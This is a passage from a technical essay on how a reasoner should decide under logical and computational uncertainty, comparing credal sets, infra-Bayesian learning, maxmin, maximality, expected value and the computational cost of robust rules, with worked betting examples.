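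Limited computation causes some of this ignorance. A reasoner can refer to "every program shorter than a million bits" in a single phrase but examine only a tiny fraction of them. It has technically listed the rest, but it knows nothing about what they predict.

### Doubt that more thinking would not remove

DiGiovanni's case for credal sets doesn't depend on limited computing power. He separates it from the infra-Bayesian concern about environments more complex than the reasoner. He also rejects the idea that a range of probabilities merely stands in for the exact number one would reach after thinking longer.

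He uses "credence" to mean a judgement of how plausible something is, not the odds at which one would bet. He argues that any exact number is arbitrary when many considerations conflict and the evidence doesn't favour one way of weighing them over others. His example is whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A pause could give researchers and institutions time to prepare, but it could also come too early to be useful or help less careful developers catch up. Someone who has studied these considerations might, if forced to answer, guess that a pause would reduce the risk, yet see no good reason for the guess.

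He distinguishes this state from thinking that both answers are equally likely by asking what a little extra evidence would do. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter in favour of a pause. If the number rose to 40,000, someone who had thought both answers equally likely would now have to favour a pause, but someone with no idea how to weigh the considerations would still not know how to weigh them.

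The same thing happens with the simulated economy. Suppose option A pays 100 if the simulation doesn't collapse and loses 100 if it does, while option B pays 10 for certain. If the reasoner's probability of no collapse ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, A's expected value ranges from −40 to 60. Adding a bonus of 5 to A raises that range to −35 to 65, and both options remain permissible under maximality, DiGiovanni's preferred rule. A reasoner with an exact credence of 0.55 would be indifferent without the bonus and would choose A with any bonus, however small.

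Critics may reply that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. DiGiovanni accepts that the endpoints are partly arbitrary, because the underlying judgements are vague, but says a range is still less arbitrary than a point. His answer looks weaker in the simulation case, because the endpoints 0.3 and 0.8 are frequencies among other simulations, which set no limits for the new one.

DiGiovanni and the infra-Bayesians also justify credal sets in different ways. Appel and Kosoy prove that their learners will earn a certain reward. DiGiovanni thinks performance can't settle the question, because judging which beliefs perform better on the problems a reasoner will actually meet requires probabilities. If he is right, even a reasoner that had finished every calculation would still have deep uncertainty about the world. His argument extends to unfinished calculations only where the reasons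 for different answers conflict in the same way, as they do for the simulated economy but not for a remote digit of π.

### Why a set of distributions leaves no doubt about theorems

In the earlier bet on a program, the reasoner's credal set gave probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8 for the program outputting 1. No set of ordinary probability distributions can have that range. If the program outputs 1, every distribution that obeys the axioms and is certain of the program's text gives this a probability of 1. Option A is then worth 100 under every member of the set, and maxmin, minimax regret, maximality and expected value all select it.

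Using credal sets alone for logical uncertainty faces a serious objection. Replacing one probability distribution with many doesn't help if each one is logically omniscient. The distributions can disagree about the weather, but they all assign probability 1 to the correct value of every digit of π.

Representing logical doubt requires a wider space of possibilities. Hacking's personally possible cases provide one, since some of them are logically impossible. Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss replies to Savage, one of which allows for doubt in another way, by leaving some logical combinations of claims without a probability.

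Credal sets become useful once the space is wider. Program R outputs 1 if P or Q does, and Hacking's rule permitted credences from 2/3 to 11/12 that R outputs 1. These credences form a credal set. A bet like A on R outputting 1 is better than a sure 10 at every credence in the set, so every rule selects it.

But for a program with no known links to anything else, any credence from 0 to 1 is permitted. A maxmin reasoner would then refuse to pay even one cent for a ticket worth $10 if the 10^100th digit of π is 7, although a probability of one in ten is well supported. The reasoner therefore also needs some way to narrow the set of permitted credences.

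Infra-Bayesianism indirectly provides a wider space of possibilities. Kosoy notes that her forecasting method deals with sequences of observations, whereas logical induction deals with formal logic. Suppose the reasoner's environment includes a computer that displays the results of calculations. For a given calculation, a sequence in which the screen shows a 7 and one in which it shows a 3 are both possible sequences of observations, even though arithmetic allows only one of them. The reasoner can therefore treat the result of an unfinished calculation as an observation it hasn't made yet. This is not an advantage of credal sets in particular, because a single distribution over what the screen will show leaves just as much room for doubt.

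The reasoner then narrows the set by learning. "The screen shows 1 for R whenever it shows 1 for P or Q" is a partial hypothesis, and so is "each remote digit is a 7 with probability 0.1". A reasoner that has learned the second from digits it could check will buy the ticket for less than a dollar. However, infra-Bayesianism does not build in the laws of arithmetic, so the designers have to add them to the list of hypotheses or leave the reasoner to discover them as regularities in what the screen shows.

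This approach doesn't cover claims that no observation will ever settle, which may include the conjecture that there are no odd perfect numbers. It also helps little with the new economic simulation, because no regularity the reasoner has tested fixes the probability of collapse there. The set stays wide, so a maxmin reasoner would turn down bets that someone who averages the two frequencies would accept.

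## The case that expected value can absorb the uncertainty

Someone who averages the collapse rates of 20 and 70 per cent gets a single probability and can maximise expected value as usual. Bounded Bayesians, who measure belief with probabilities but adapt the rules for a reasoner with limited computation, would treat every unfinished calculation this way. They think the usual rules for uncertainty already cover doubt about which probability is right.

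### Averaging over one's own doubts

Option A gains 100 if a program outputs 1 and loses 100 otherwise, while option B pays 10 for certain. Suppose the reasoner thinks that the right probability of a 1 is either 0.4 or 0.8 and finds the two equally plausible. A is worth −20 in the first case and 60 in the second, which averages to 20. That is also what A is worth at 0.6, the average of the two probabilities. The figures agree because A's expected value rises in a straight line with the probability p:

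E[200p − 100] = 200 × E[p] − 100.

Only the average of p affects the choice, so the reasoner can act as if it were sure that p is 0.6. If it is also unsure of the weights, it can average over them in the same way.

Savage credited this point to Max Woodbury but found it unwelcome. It bothered him that people are much surer of some probabilities than of others, and that he could give only a rough probability that the next president would be a Democrat. Woodbury pointed out that if Savage represented this vagueness by attaching probabilities to the probabilities, averaging would bring back the exact number he was trying to replace. Savage left the vagueness as an open difficulty, whereas a bounded Bayesian can conclude that it makes no difference to the choice.

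A reasoner can average over possible rates and still remember the distribution behind the average. For example, one reasoner may know only that either 40 or 80 per cent of the programs in a family output 1, with equal chances, while another knows that the rate in its own family is exactly 60 per cent. Both start with a credence of 0.6 that a program from their family outputs 1, so both should choose A. If each then sees a second program from its family output 1, the first reasoner's probability for the 80 per cent rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and its credence that the next program outputs 1 rises to about 0.67, while the second reasoner's credence stays at 0.6.

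However, the argument depends on weights that it does not provide. When A is a bet that the simulated economy will not collapse, let w be the weight on the simplified models, which collapse 20 per cent of the time. The probability of no collapse is then 0.3 + 0.5w, so A beats B exactly when w is above 1/2. At 1/2 the reasoner is indifferent, and any small change in w from there makes one bet better than the other.

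DiGiovanni, in *Should you go with your best guess?*, doubts that such weights improve a belief. If the considerations behind the two figures conflict, those behind the weights often will too. Equal weights don't solve this, because they depend on how one divides up the possibilities. He uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1. The probability that a side is shorter than 1/2 is 1/2 if one spreads credence evenly over lengths, but 1/4 if evenly over the areas of the faces. Similarly, if the reasoner noticed that its simplified models came in two kinds and gave all three resulting groups equal weight, w would rise to 2/3 and A would be worth about 27.

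A bounded Bayesian can answer that the reasoner has to choose anyway, so it might as well use its best guess at the weights. DiGiovanni replies that a guess made under pressure may not be what the reasoner believes. Someone who cannot rank two options by their consequences can decide on other grounds, such as a duty to stop an ongoing wrong. That reply is reasonable for a person deciding where to give money, but it is less helpful to a reasoner choosing between A and B, where only the payoffs matter.

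### Sure losses and dominated options

Defenders of single probabilities also argue that a reasoner without them will sometimes turn down a guaranteed gain. Elga argued this in 2010 with a pair of bets, adapted here. The first bet wins 14 if the program outputs 1 and loses 10 otherwise. The second loses 10 if the program outputs 1 and wins 14 otherwise. Taking both bets gains 4 whatever happens.

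A reasoner with a single probability always accepts at least one of the two bets, because the first is favourable when the probability is above about 0.42 and the second when it is below about 0.58. A maxmin reasoner whose credal set runs from 0.4 to 0.8 may refuse both if they are offered one at a time, because their lowest expected values are −0.4 and −5.2. It then gets nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed a gain of 4.

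The reasoner avoids the loss if it knows both bets are coming and compares whole plans, because taking both bets is worth 4 under every distribution in its set. DiGiovanni holds more generally that people with indeterminate beliefs can avoid dominated strategies without acting against their preferences. But the reasoner can plan this way only if it foresees the second bet, and limits on computation make that harder.

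The other classic argument rests on a complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. If there are finitely many cases and strategies can be mixed at random, every undominated strategy maximises expected value for some probability distribution over the cases.

For example, a third option might gain 50 on a 1 and lose 60 otherwise. Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B is better in both cases, with an average gain of 55 on a 1 and an average loss of 45 otherwise. No value of p makes the third option the best of the three, because it beats B only when p is above 0.64 and beats A only when p is below 0.44.

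Maxmin can select an option with a similar defect. In Troffaes's coin example, it selects a sure payment of 2.35, even though for every chance of heads in the interval, at least one other bet has a higher expected value. Some random mixture of the other bets therefore has a higher expected value than the sure payment across the whole interval. A maxmin reasoner could avoid this by also considering mixtures.

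For logical uncertainty, whether one option dominates another depends on which cases count. If only logically possible cases count, a program that in fact outputs 1 has just one case. A yields 100 in that case and B yields 10, so A dominates B, and the reasoner must know the output to avoid a dominated choice. If both outputs count as cases, as Hacking's weakening of the Dutch book argument allows, neither option dominates the other. A is best when p is above 0.55 and B is best when p is below it, so a maxmin reasoner who picks B also passes the test.

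The theorem therefore either requires logical omniscience or lets the reasoner act on almost any probability. DiGiovanni similarly thinks that both kinds of argument constrain beliefs only weakly. The fact that someone's choices fit some distribution does not show that they believe it, let alone that they have good reason to believe it.

### A hypothesis for everything the models omit

An average over models covers only the models on the list. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and colleagues, 1962) records a discussion of this objection at a 1959 meeting of statisticians. George Barnard argued that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data, because someone with more imagination can always suggest another. Savage answered that one can complete any list by adding "something else". He thought this catch-all usually has a very small probability, but admitted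 that the probability of the data given "something else" is especially vague.

Barnard asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else", meaning a hypothesis that hasn't been listed, and nobody can answer that. Dennis Lindley, a Bayesian, was content to give the omitted hypotheses a probability of ε and make his forecasts conditional on the ones he had listed. Barnard pointed out that ε might be anything up to 1, even though the letter suggests a small number.

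Savage's example was the melting point of californium. A list of possible temperatures omits the possibility that the element might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass. A thermometer reading still yields a probability distribution for the melting point, assuming there is one, and the catch-all for other possibilities doesn't enter the calculation. Barnard objected that such figures are hard to compare. If two pennies each have a one-third probability of being fair, but the probabilities were calculated from different lists of alternatives, the two figures may not justify the same action.

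I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is off if the condition fails. Few practical decisions come with such a clause, but the catch-all sometimes matters too little to change them. In the earlier example of unlisted possibilities, A was worth 20 if a listed hypothesis was true and at worst −100 if none was, while B was worth 10 either way. If the catch-all has probability ε, A's expected value is at least

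20(1 − ε) − 100ε = 20 − 120ε,

which is more than 10 whenever ε is below 1/12, or about 8 per cent. Below that level, the reasoner can choose A without knowing anything about what the catch-all implies. If A could lose a million instead of 100, ε would have to be below about one in 100,000. Savage's assurance that "something else" is improbable is therefore good enough for small bets, but a reasoner that might do enormous damage needs a number that nobody knows how to estimate.

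### Worst cases and beliefs that never narrow

Bounded Bayesians can also point to drawbacks of the alternatives. Suppose a project gains 1,000 unless its design has a flaw, in which case it loses a million, and the calculation that would reveal a flaw is unfinished. A reasoner that gives a flaw one chance in 10,000 values the project at about 900 and goes ahead. For a reasoner whose credal set runs from one in a billion to one in 100, the project's worst expected value is about −9,000, so if it follows maxmin it does nothing.

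That refusal may be wise if one in 100 is a serious possibility. But as the set of distributions widens, almost every bold option scores badly under maxmin, because some distribution makes it ruinous. Doing nothing can look ruinous too, since the project might have prevented a disaster. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this problem only when its hypotheses are informative enough to exclude such distributions.

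Maximality has the opposite fault of permitting too much. DiGiovanni discusses Mogensen's comparison of the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to sick children. Bed nets may increase population growth, which could affect innovation, natural resources and the risk of extinction. Some plausible probability distributions favour one charity and some favour the other, so maximality permits a donation to either. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject indeterminate beliefs.

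DiGiovanni replies that maximality gives sensible advice about ordinary aims. For example, no plausible probability distribution makes it safer to wander blindly in the road than to use the pavement. He attributes the problem to the aim of improving the entire future impartially, and he thinks that choosing beliefs because of the decisions they support is motivated reasoning. His answer is persuasive for charities but applies to fewer cases here, because a bet on an unfinished calculation can be indeterminate even when the reasoner's aims are modest.

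#### Belief inertia

Credal sets can also fail to narrow as evidence comes in, a problem known as belief inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* considers a coin of unknown bias and a person whose credal set includes every credence function compatible with the evidence. Before any tosses, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1. After 500 heads and 500 tails, the range is the same, instead of narrowing around 1/2 as one would expect. This is because, for every value in the range, the set includes a starting credence function that responds so weakly to the tosses that it ends up at that value.

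One might exclude the extreme opinions by requiring every member of the set to start between, say, 0.1 and 0.9 and to keep an open mind about every possible bias. Vallinder proves that this does not help, since the final range always includes the original one. His proof uses beta distributions, a standard family of opinions about a coin. Each has two positive parameters, α and β, and gives heads a probability of

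(α + heads seen) / (α + β + tosses seen).

With α = 8,300 and β = 1,700, the probability of heads starts at 0.83. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it falls to 8,800/11,000, or 0.8. Larger parameters would make it move even less.

Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of α to β, but that limits only the starting probability, and both parameters can still be arbitrarily large. Limiting their sum does work. If α + β is at most 10, every member of the set is between about 0.495 and 0.505 after the same 1,000 tosses. But this limit assumes that one's initial opinion deserves no more weight than ten tosses, and nothing in the evidence supports that assumption. People who adopted credal sets to avoid going beyond their evidence will find this uncomfortable.

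The problem extends beyond coins. Vallinder argues that if the evidence alone has to determine the set, a person's credence in any claim that the evidence does not logically settle will stay as wide as possible. Such a reasoner could check a trillion digits of π, find that one in ten is a 7, and still have no opinion about whether the next digit is a 7.

James Joyce, the philosopher whose version of credal sets Vallinder criticises, accepts the result for the coin. In his view, someone who knows nothing about the bias also knows nothing about how the tosses should change their mind. Other defenders could discard any member of the set that gave the observed tosses too low a probability, though the result may then depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. They could also weight the members and adjust the weights as evidence arrives, or let people choose their initial sets more freely.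 The last reply gives up much of the advantage of sets over single probabilities, whose supposed flaw was that people had to choose them arbitrarily.

A single probability does not guarantee fast learning either. The person who started at 0.83 would need more than 56,000 tosses, half of them heads, before their probability fell below 0.55. It would still fall that far eventually, whereas the credal set as a whole never narrows.

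### Judging by results

DiGiovanni argues that asking which reasoner earns more can't settle the dispute, because any answer assumes the probabilities in dispute. Suppose a reasoner faces the choice between A and B for each of 1,000 programs. If 600 of them output 1, choosing A every time earns 20,000 and choosing B every time earns 10,000. If only 400 do, A loses 20,000 and B still earns 10,000. So anyone who predicts that the reasoner with a credence of 0.6 will earn more than the maxmin reasoner must already have a view about how many programs output 1.

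Gregory Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, instead argues from experience. Skilled forecasters give exact probabilities for unclear geopolitical questions and do better than chance, so exact guesses seem to contain information. DiGiovanni replies that an indeterminate forecast differs from a random one, and that success in geopolitics may not carry over to unprecedented events. He adds that nobody has shown that arbitrarily many decimal places help.

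His charge has less force for the many calculations a reasoner eventually finishes. If it has given each of thousands of programs a 0.6 probability of outputting 1, and later run them, it can count how many did. It still has to assume that the next program resembles the earlier ones, but the record gives it a reason to. It has no such record for the new economic simulation, so the charge still holds there.

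### Thinking as an act with a price

Savage's gambler seemed obliged to compute a digit of π even if the work cost more than the prize. To solve this, Good distinguished two types of rationality in 1971. The first maximises expected value as if thinking were free, while the second also subtracts the cost of thinking. If the prize for naming the digit is 1, a guess is worth 0.1 and a correct calculation is worth 1 minus its cost. The gambler should compute the digit if that costs less than 0.9, and otherwise guess.

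The same reasoning puts a price on running the program before choosing between A and B. At a credence of 0.6, A is worth 20 now. A reasoner that ran the program first would take A after a 1 and B after anything else, for an expected value of

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64.

Settling the output is therefore worth up to 44. For a maxmin reasoner with a probability range of 0.4 to 0.8, the best choice without the answer is B, worth 10. Running the program first is worth 46 in the worst case, when the probability is 0.4, so settling the output is worth up to 36 to this reasoner.

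Under minimax regret, the reasoner would pay up to 52 to run the program. If running it costs c, this does worse than choosing A at once by at most c − 22, when the probability is 0.8. Choosing A at once does worse than choosing B by 30 when the probability is 0.4. Running the program therefore has the smaller maximum regret as long as c is below 52. The table also includes a reasoner that knows nothing about the output.

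| Range of probabilities | Expected value at the midpoint | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 44 | 36 | 52 |
| 0 to 1 | 45 | 0 | 90 |

A maxmin reasoner in complete ignorance would pay nothing to learn the program's output. In its worst case the program does not output 1, and B, which it would have chosen anyway, is the right choice. This result depends on the payoffs. If the alternative to A were the opposite bet instead of a sure 10, a maxmin reasoner that could not randomise would pay up to 200. Still, it is awkward that a rule designed for ignorance can assign no value to removing it.

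Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a method for programs. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the resulting choice, minus a penalty for the time it takes. Their program for the board game Othello estimated this value for each step of its search and took the most valuable step first. It soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined far fewer of them.

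To make the estimates quick to compute, Russell and Wefald's program treated each step as if it were the last, which they knew could lead to mistakes. Suppose the program in bet A outputs 1 exactly when two hidden bits agree. The first bit is a fair coin toss, and the second matches it with probability 0.6. Learning either bit alone leaves the probability of a 1 at 0.6, so a reasoner that looks only one step ahead sees no value in it. Learning both reveals the output and is worth 44. If computing each bit reduces the payoff by 10, this reasoner computes neither and misses a net gain of 24.

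#### The regress

Looking further ahead takes more computation, and so does any other way of choosing what to compute. If 1,000 calculations might help the reasoner decide on the bet, and estimating the value of each one lowers the payoff by 0.1, then estimating them all would lower it by 100, although perfect knowledge of the output is worth only 44. The reasoner could first estimate which estimates are worth making, but that takes computation too, and the same problem recurs at every further level.

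The regress has to stop at some rule that the reasoner follows without first calculating whether it is worth following. Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in 1995 that one should judge whole programs instead of single steps of reasoning. The best program is the one that performs best, on average, on the machine it runs on. The designers then do the work of finding a good rule, and the program only has to follow it. But the average is taken over the problems the program will face, so the designers need a probability distribution over those problems. DiGiovanni's objection therefore applies to the designers as much as to the reasoner.

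Laskey's *The Bounded Bayesian* (1992) asks what theory could justify the part of a reasoner that selects its models. Ideally, her reasoner would average over a large set of models, but it can handle only two at a time. At each step it forecasts with its current model, draws another and switches if the other is more probable given the data so far. Comparing two models requires only the ratio of their probabilities, so the reasoner never has to sum over the whole set.

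Laskey proves that if the set of models is finite and includes the correct one, and the search keeps returning to every model, the forecasts converge on the correct forecasts. So even a crude search rule can eventually succeed, and the reasoner can use it without solving the regress. But the proof doesn't establish how quickly the forecasts converge, and Laskey acknowledges that short-term performance matters more to real forecasters. Each newly drawn model also has to account for all the past data, which may be too much work.

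### How people treat hard calculations

Economists have tested whether people react to difficult calculations as they react to risk or to unknown odds. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter paid out the contents of one box chosen at random. In the version Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the experimenter paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. The mirror involves no risk, so subjects can be unsure only of the arithmetic.

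The study had 673 subjects, 184 of them in the main treatment, and each valued both versions of 12 tasks in random order. In lotteries, people typically overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. Oprea found the same pattern in the mirrors, at roughly the same strength. People also gave extra weight to losses in mirrors, even though these mirrors could not cost them anything. Those who made larger errors on mirrors departed further from expected value on lotteries.

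Critics who reanalysed the data traced the close match to the three quarters of subjects who had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Those subjects' answers were unusually noisy, so some may have misunderstood the mirrors. Oprea replied that the two kinds of error are about as strongly correlated among subjects who made no such mistakes. The similarity is therefore weaker than it first appeared, but the link between how people handle risk and how they handle arithmetic has held up better.

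*Caution in the Face of Complexity* (De Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,245 subjects, that tested for something closer to Ellsberg's pattern. In the first, subjects received evidence about which of two colours a ball was, then valued two bets, one on each colour, that paid $30 if correct. Working out the chances required Bayes's rule. Whatever a subject concluded, at least one colour had to have a probability of 1/2 or more, so someone who maximises expected value should value at least one of the bets as highly as a 50/50 lottery for the same prize. On average, subjects valued the bets at $12.70 and the lottery at $14.30.

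This directly tests the averaging argument. Subjects who distrust their own calculation can average over the ways it might have gone wrong, but their probabilities of winning the two bets will still add up to 1. Doubt about the calculation therefore cannot explain why they value both bets less than the lottery, unless they dislike the doubt itself.

The other experiments gave similar results. When the bet was on which of two circles contained more dots, subjects with below-median confidence valued a bet on the side they preferred at about $1 less than a 50/50 lottery. They valued a multi-stage lottery with an overall chance of one half at $2.60 less than a simple one. The undervaluation was greatest among people who were both unsure of their answers and averse to unknown odds in a separate Ellsberg task. It vanished when de Clippel and colleagues made the first task conceptually simple but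 kept its arithmetic. They suggest that complexity creates a kind of "internal ambiguity", which people treat like an urn of unknown composition.

Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016) propose a reverse explanation, that people avoid Ellsberg's urn partly because it is complicated. Their subjects chose among simple lotteries, complicated lotteries with known odds, and a lottery resembling the urn. They found that aversion to complexity plays a separate role in these choices. De Clippel and colleagues accept that their data fit several accounts, including a general dislike of options that people understand poorly.

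None of this settles how a reasoner should treat an unfinished calculation. A subject who values the $22.50 mirror at $20 will sell it for $21 and lose $1.50, no matter how many other people would do the same. Ellsberg's choices are also common, and people still disagree about whether they are rational. Caution about hard problems may be a sound habit for someone who often makes mistakes or deals with better-informed sellers, but a machine with a long record of its own errors could correct for them directly.

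## Whether robust rules are any easier to follow

A reasoner short of computing power might switch to a robust rule to save work, since it would no longer need an exact probability for every claim. The choice between A and B does become simpler, because a maxmin reasoner only has to check whether A's expected value could fall below B's sure 10. But with many options or many connected beliefs, finding the worst case often takes more computation than finding an average.

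### Learning to choose by the worst case

Kosoy and Pathak studied how quickly a learner that follows maxmin can compute its choices. Their problem, called robust bandits, is a simple form of the repeated choice in infra-Bayesianism. In each round the learner picks an option, and an opponent picks any distribution of outcomes that the true partial hypothesis allows for that option. Regret is again the learner's total shortfall from the best worst-case reward. Kosoy had already shown that regret can grow as slowly as √T over T rounds in a broad class of these problems, but that result did not limit how long the learner could take to compute each choice.

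The new result covers a special case in which every option x and every outcome y is a list of numbers. The options fill a round ball, in as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and so do the outcomes. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in both lists. Each hypothesis is a set of equations,

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

that the average outcome has to satisfy. The learner doesn't know the coefficients B, C and d. If there are fewer equations than numbers in y, they leave part of the outcome open, and the opponent can choose that part. Kosoy and Pathak also exclude equations whose solutions barely touch the ball of outcomes.

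Their learner runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows about as fast as √T. It starts by treating only a narrow range of outcomes as possible, so its estimates of the worst case are too optimistic. It picks the option with the highest estimate and plays it repeatedly. Either the option earns about as much as estimated, or the outcomes fall outside the range and the learner widens it. Each widening is large enough that there can be only about log T of them.

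In an earlier version, the learner played each option for a fixed number of rounds before checking the outcomes, and its regret over T rounds grew as T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T with a version that checks after every round and moves on as soon as the evidence against its estimate is strong enough. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. No learner can improve on √T by more than constant and logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, which have that limit.

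The learner also has to find the option with the best worst case, which means maximising a minimum. With round balls and linear equations, a standard technique called duality turns the minimum into a maximum. This leaves a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints, which an existing algorithm can solve quickly.

Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard. Anyone with a fast learner for them could also solve every problem in NP quickly, at least with the help of random choices. Any one of three changes is enough:

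- The outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball. A simplex is the set of lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, such as the probabilities of a finite list of events.
- The options fill a shape with flat faces, such as a cube.
- The coefficients C depend on the option.

In all three cases, finding the option with the best worst case is hard even for a planner that knows the true hypothesis. Learning must then be hard too, because if a fast learner existed, the planner could find that option by having the learner play against a simulated opponent that always picks the worst outcome.

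The cube shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose an option gives each of n points a number from −1 to 1, and some pairs of points are linked. The outcome has one entry for each link and a final entry, s, which is the reward. The hypothesis sets each link's entry to a small multiple γ of the difference between its two points' numbers, and leaves s open. The squares of all the entries can add up to at most 1, so the worst possible reward for option x is

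v(x) = −√(1 − γ² × D),

where D is the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all linked pairs. Bigger differences leave less room for a negative reward. Calculating v(x) for one option is easy. To find the best option, though, the planner has to give every point either −1 or 1 so that as many links as possible join points with opposite numbers. This is a well-known NP-hard problem called MAX-CUT. With 400 points there are more than 10^120 ways to divide them, too many for any computer to try.

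A planner that treated high and low values of s as equally likely would have nothing to search for, because every option would have an expected reward of 0. The extra work here comes from the worst-case rule. When the coefficients depend on the option, a planner that maximised expected value would face the same problem as one using the worst-case rule, because each option in that proof has only one possible average outcome.

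Kosoy and Pathak also describe a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard. The true hypothesis is a hidden group of k points out of n, and the best option is to name that group. The opponent can show the learner the same network of links every round, and the learner earns the full reward only if it names k points that are all linked to one another. Finding such a group is NP-complete. Someone who maximised expected value and expected to see the same network next time would need to find the same group, so again the difficulty is not due to maxmin.

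None of this affects a learner with a short list of separate options. Kosoy and Pathak note that an existing algorithm keeps regret low and runs quickly in this case, so a repeated choice between A and B would be easy.

### Why a minimum can take more work than an average

A credal network is a Bayesian network with a credal set in place of each exact distribution in its tables. *CREPO* (2021) explains that a credal network represents every Bayesian network one can form by choosing one distribution from each set. To find the lowest probability of an event, a reasoner has to search all of these networks.

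Suppose two independent bits each have a probability of between 0.2 and 0.8 of being 1. If the probabilities are p and q, the bits match with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The lowest value is 0.32, when one probability is 0.2 and the other is 0.8. The worst value of q therefore depends on p, so the reasoner can't find the worst value of each separately. With 400 ranges, there are 2^400 combinations of endpoints.

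A Bayesian who is unsure of p and q can often avoid this search. If the two doubts are independent and each probability averages 0.5, the Bayesian can enter 0.5 in both tables and get the right average, 0.5, from one calculation. This works in any Bayesian network if doubts about different tables are independent, because the probability of each combination of values is a product of one number from each table.

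Some algorithms can find the minimum without trying every combination, but only in some networks. A polytree is a network with no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows. Exact inference in an ordinary Bayesian network of this shape is fast if each variable depends directly on only a few others. De Campos and Cozman (2005) proved in *The Inferential Complexity of Bayesian and Credal Networks* that finding the bounds on a probability is NP-hard for credal networks of the same shape.

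Their proof needed variables with more and more possible values. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) shows that three values per variable are enough, even in trees, which are simpler than polytrees. According to *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks*, inference in a tree can be hard even if one variable has three values and all the others have two. Fast algorithms exist for polytrees in which every variable has two values.

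*Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) proves that credal inference in networks of any shape is complete for a class called NP^PP. Solving a problem in this class amounts to guessing the right choice of tables and then checking the guess with a calculation about as hard as ordinary exact inference. The credal version therefore adds a search to a problem that is already hard in the worst case.

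These are worst-case results, and approximate methods exist. *CREPO* describes one that replaces the search with a series of simpler linear problems and ordinary inferences on the same network. But a search that misses the worst combination will overestimate the minimum and make an option look safer than it is.

Sampling has the same weakness. Suppose an option is worth −100 under one model in a million and 10 under all the others. A reasoner that samples 1,000 models at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the bad one, so it will almost certainly estimate both the average and the minimum at 10. Its estimate of the average is wrong by about 0.0001, and its estimate of the minimum by 110. If the option were worth minus a trillion under the bad model, the estimated average would be badly wrong too, so sampling estimates the average well only when the stakes are limited.

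Worst-case reasoning can also be quicker. If B guarantees 10 and the reasoner finds one model under which A is worth −20, it can reject A under maxmin without searching further. A crude bound may be enough. For the two bits, the lowest possible values of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) are both 0.04, so the bits match with a probability of at least 0.08. This bound is easy to compute and never too high, but it is well below the true minimum of 0.32, and a reasoner that relied on such bounds would turn down many good options.

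### Where the credal set comes from

Before it can follow a robust rule, the reasoner has to decide which distributions belong in its credal set. Suppose A is now a bet that program R outputs 1, and R outputs 1 exactly when program P or program Q does. The reasoner has a credence of 0.4 that P outputs 1 and the same credence for Q. The probability that R outputs 1 could be as low as 0.4, if P and Q output 1 in exactly the same cases, or as high as 0.8, if they never both output 1. The reasoner also has a credence of 0.2 that another program, S, outputs 1. With more work, it could prove that P and Q both output 1 only when S does. The probability that both output 1 would then be at most 0.2, so the lower end of the range for R would rise to 0.6.

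| What the reasoner has proved | Probability that R outputs 1 | Lowest expected value of A | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how P and Q are related | 0.4 to 0.8 | −20 | B |
| P and Q both output 1 only if S does | 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | A |
| P and Q never both output 1 | 0.8 | 60 | A |

The choice switches from B to A when the lower end of the probability range passes 0.55. The programs' code already entails the link with S, so the reasoner is logically uncertain about which credal set its information supports until it finds the proof. With thousands of linked programs, even calculating the range from links it has already proved can be as hard as satisfiability. If the reasoner's credences don't already restrict a logical formula's inputs, the upper end of the formula's probability range is above 0 exactly when some combination of inputs makes the formula true.

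The reasoner could use the widest set of probabilities it has not ruled out. It then doesn't need to assign probabilities to the sets themselves, but the set includes everything it has not had time to exclude. If it hasn't read R's code, the range runs from 0 to 1 and A's worst expected value is −100. So the less the reasoner has computed, the more cautious it is, whether or not the bet is bad.

Expected value can have the same problem. At the midpoints of the first two ranges, 0.6 and 0.7, A is worth 20 and 40, so a reasoner that uses midpoints picks A both times. But if B paid 30 instead of 10, that reasoner would switch from B to A after the proof, while the maxmin reasoner would stay with B. Both rules depend on unfinished calculations, and the payoffs determine which is more sensitive in a given case.

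### Rules that ask for less

Some robust methods avoid calculating an exact worst case. They are related to satisficing, which Herbert Simon described in the 1950s. A satisficer sets a target, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. If one option in 20 meets the target, a satisficer examines about 20 on average, whether there are a thousand options or 10^30.

Lowering the target can make a hard problem easy. In the example with linked points, finding the division that separates the most linked pairs is NP-hard, but separating at least half of all linked pairs is simple. The planner places the points one at a time, putting each in the group with fewer of the points it is linked to. The best division might separate up to twice as many pairs, and the planner won't know how many more.

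Satisficing reduces the search among options but not the work of evaluating each one. If the target payoff is 50, the reasoner can reject B immediately, but it has to run the program to find out whether A will reach the target.

#### Robust decision making

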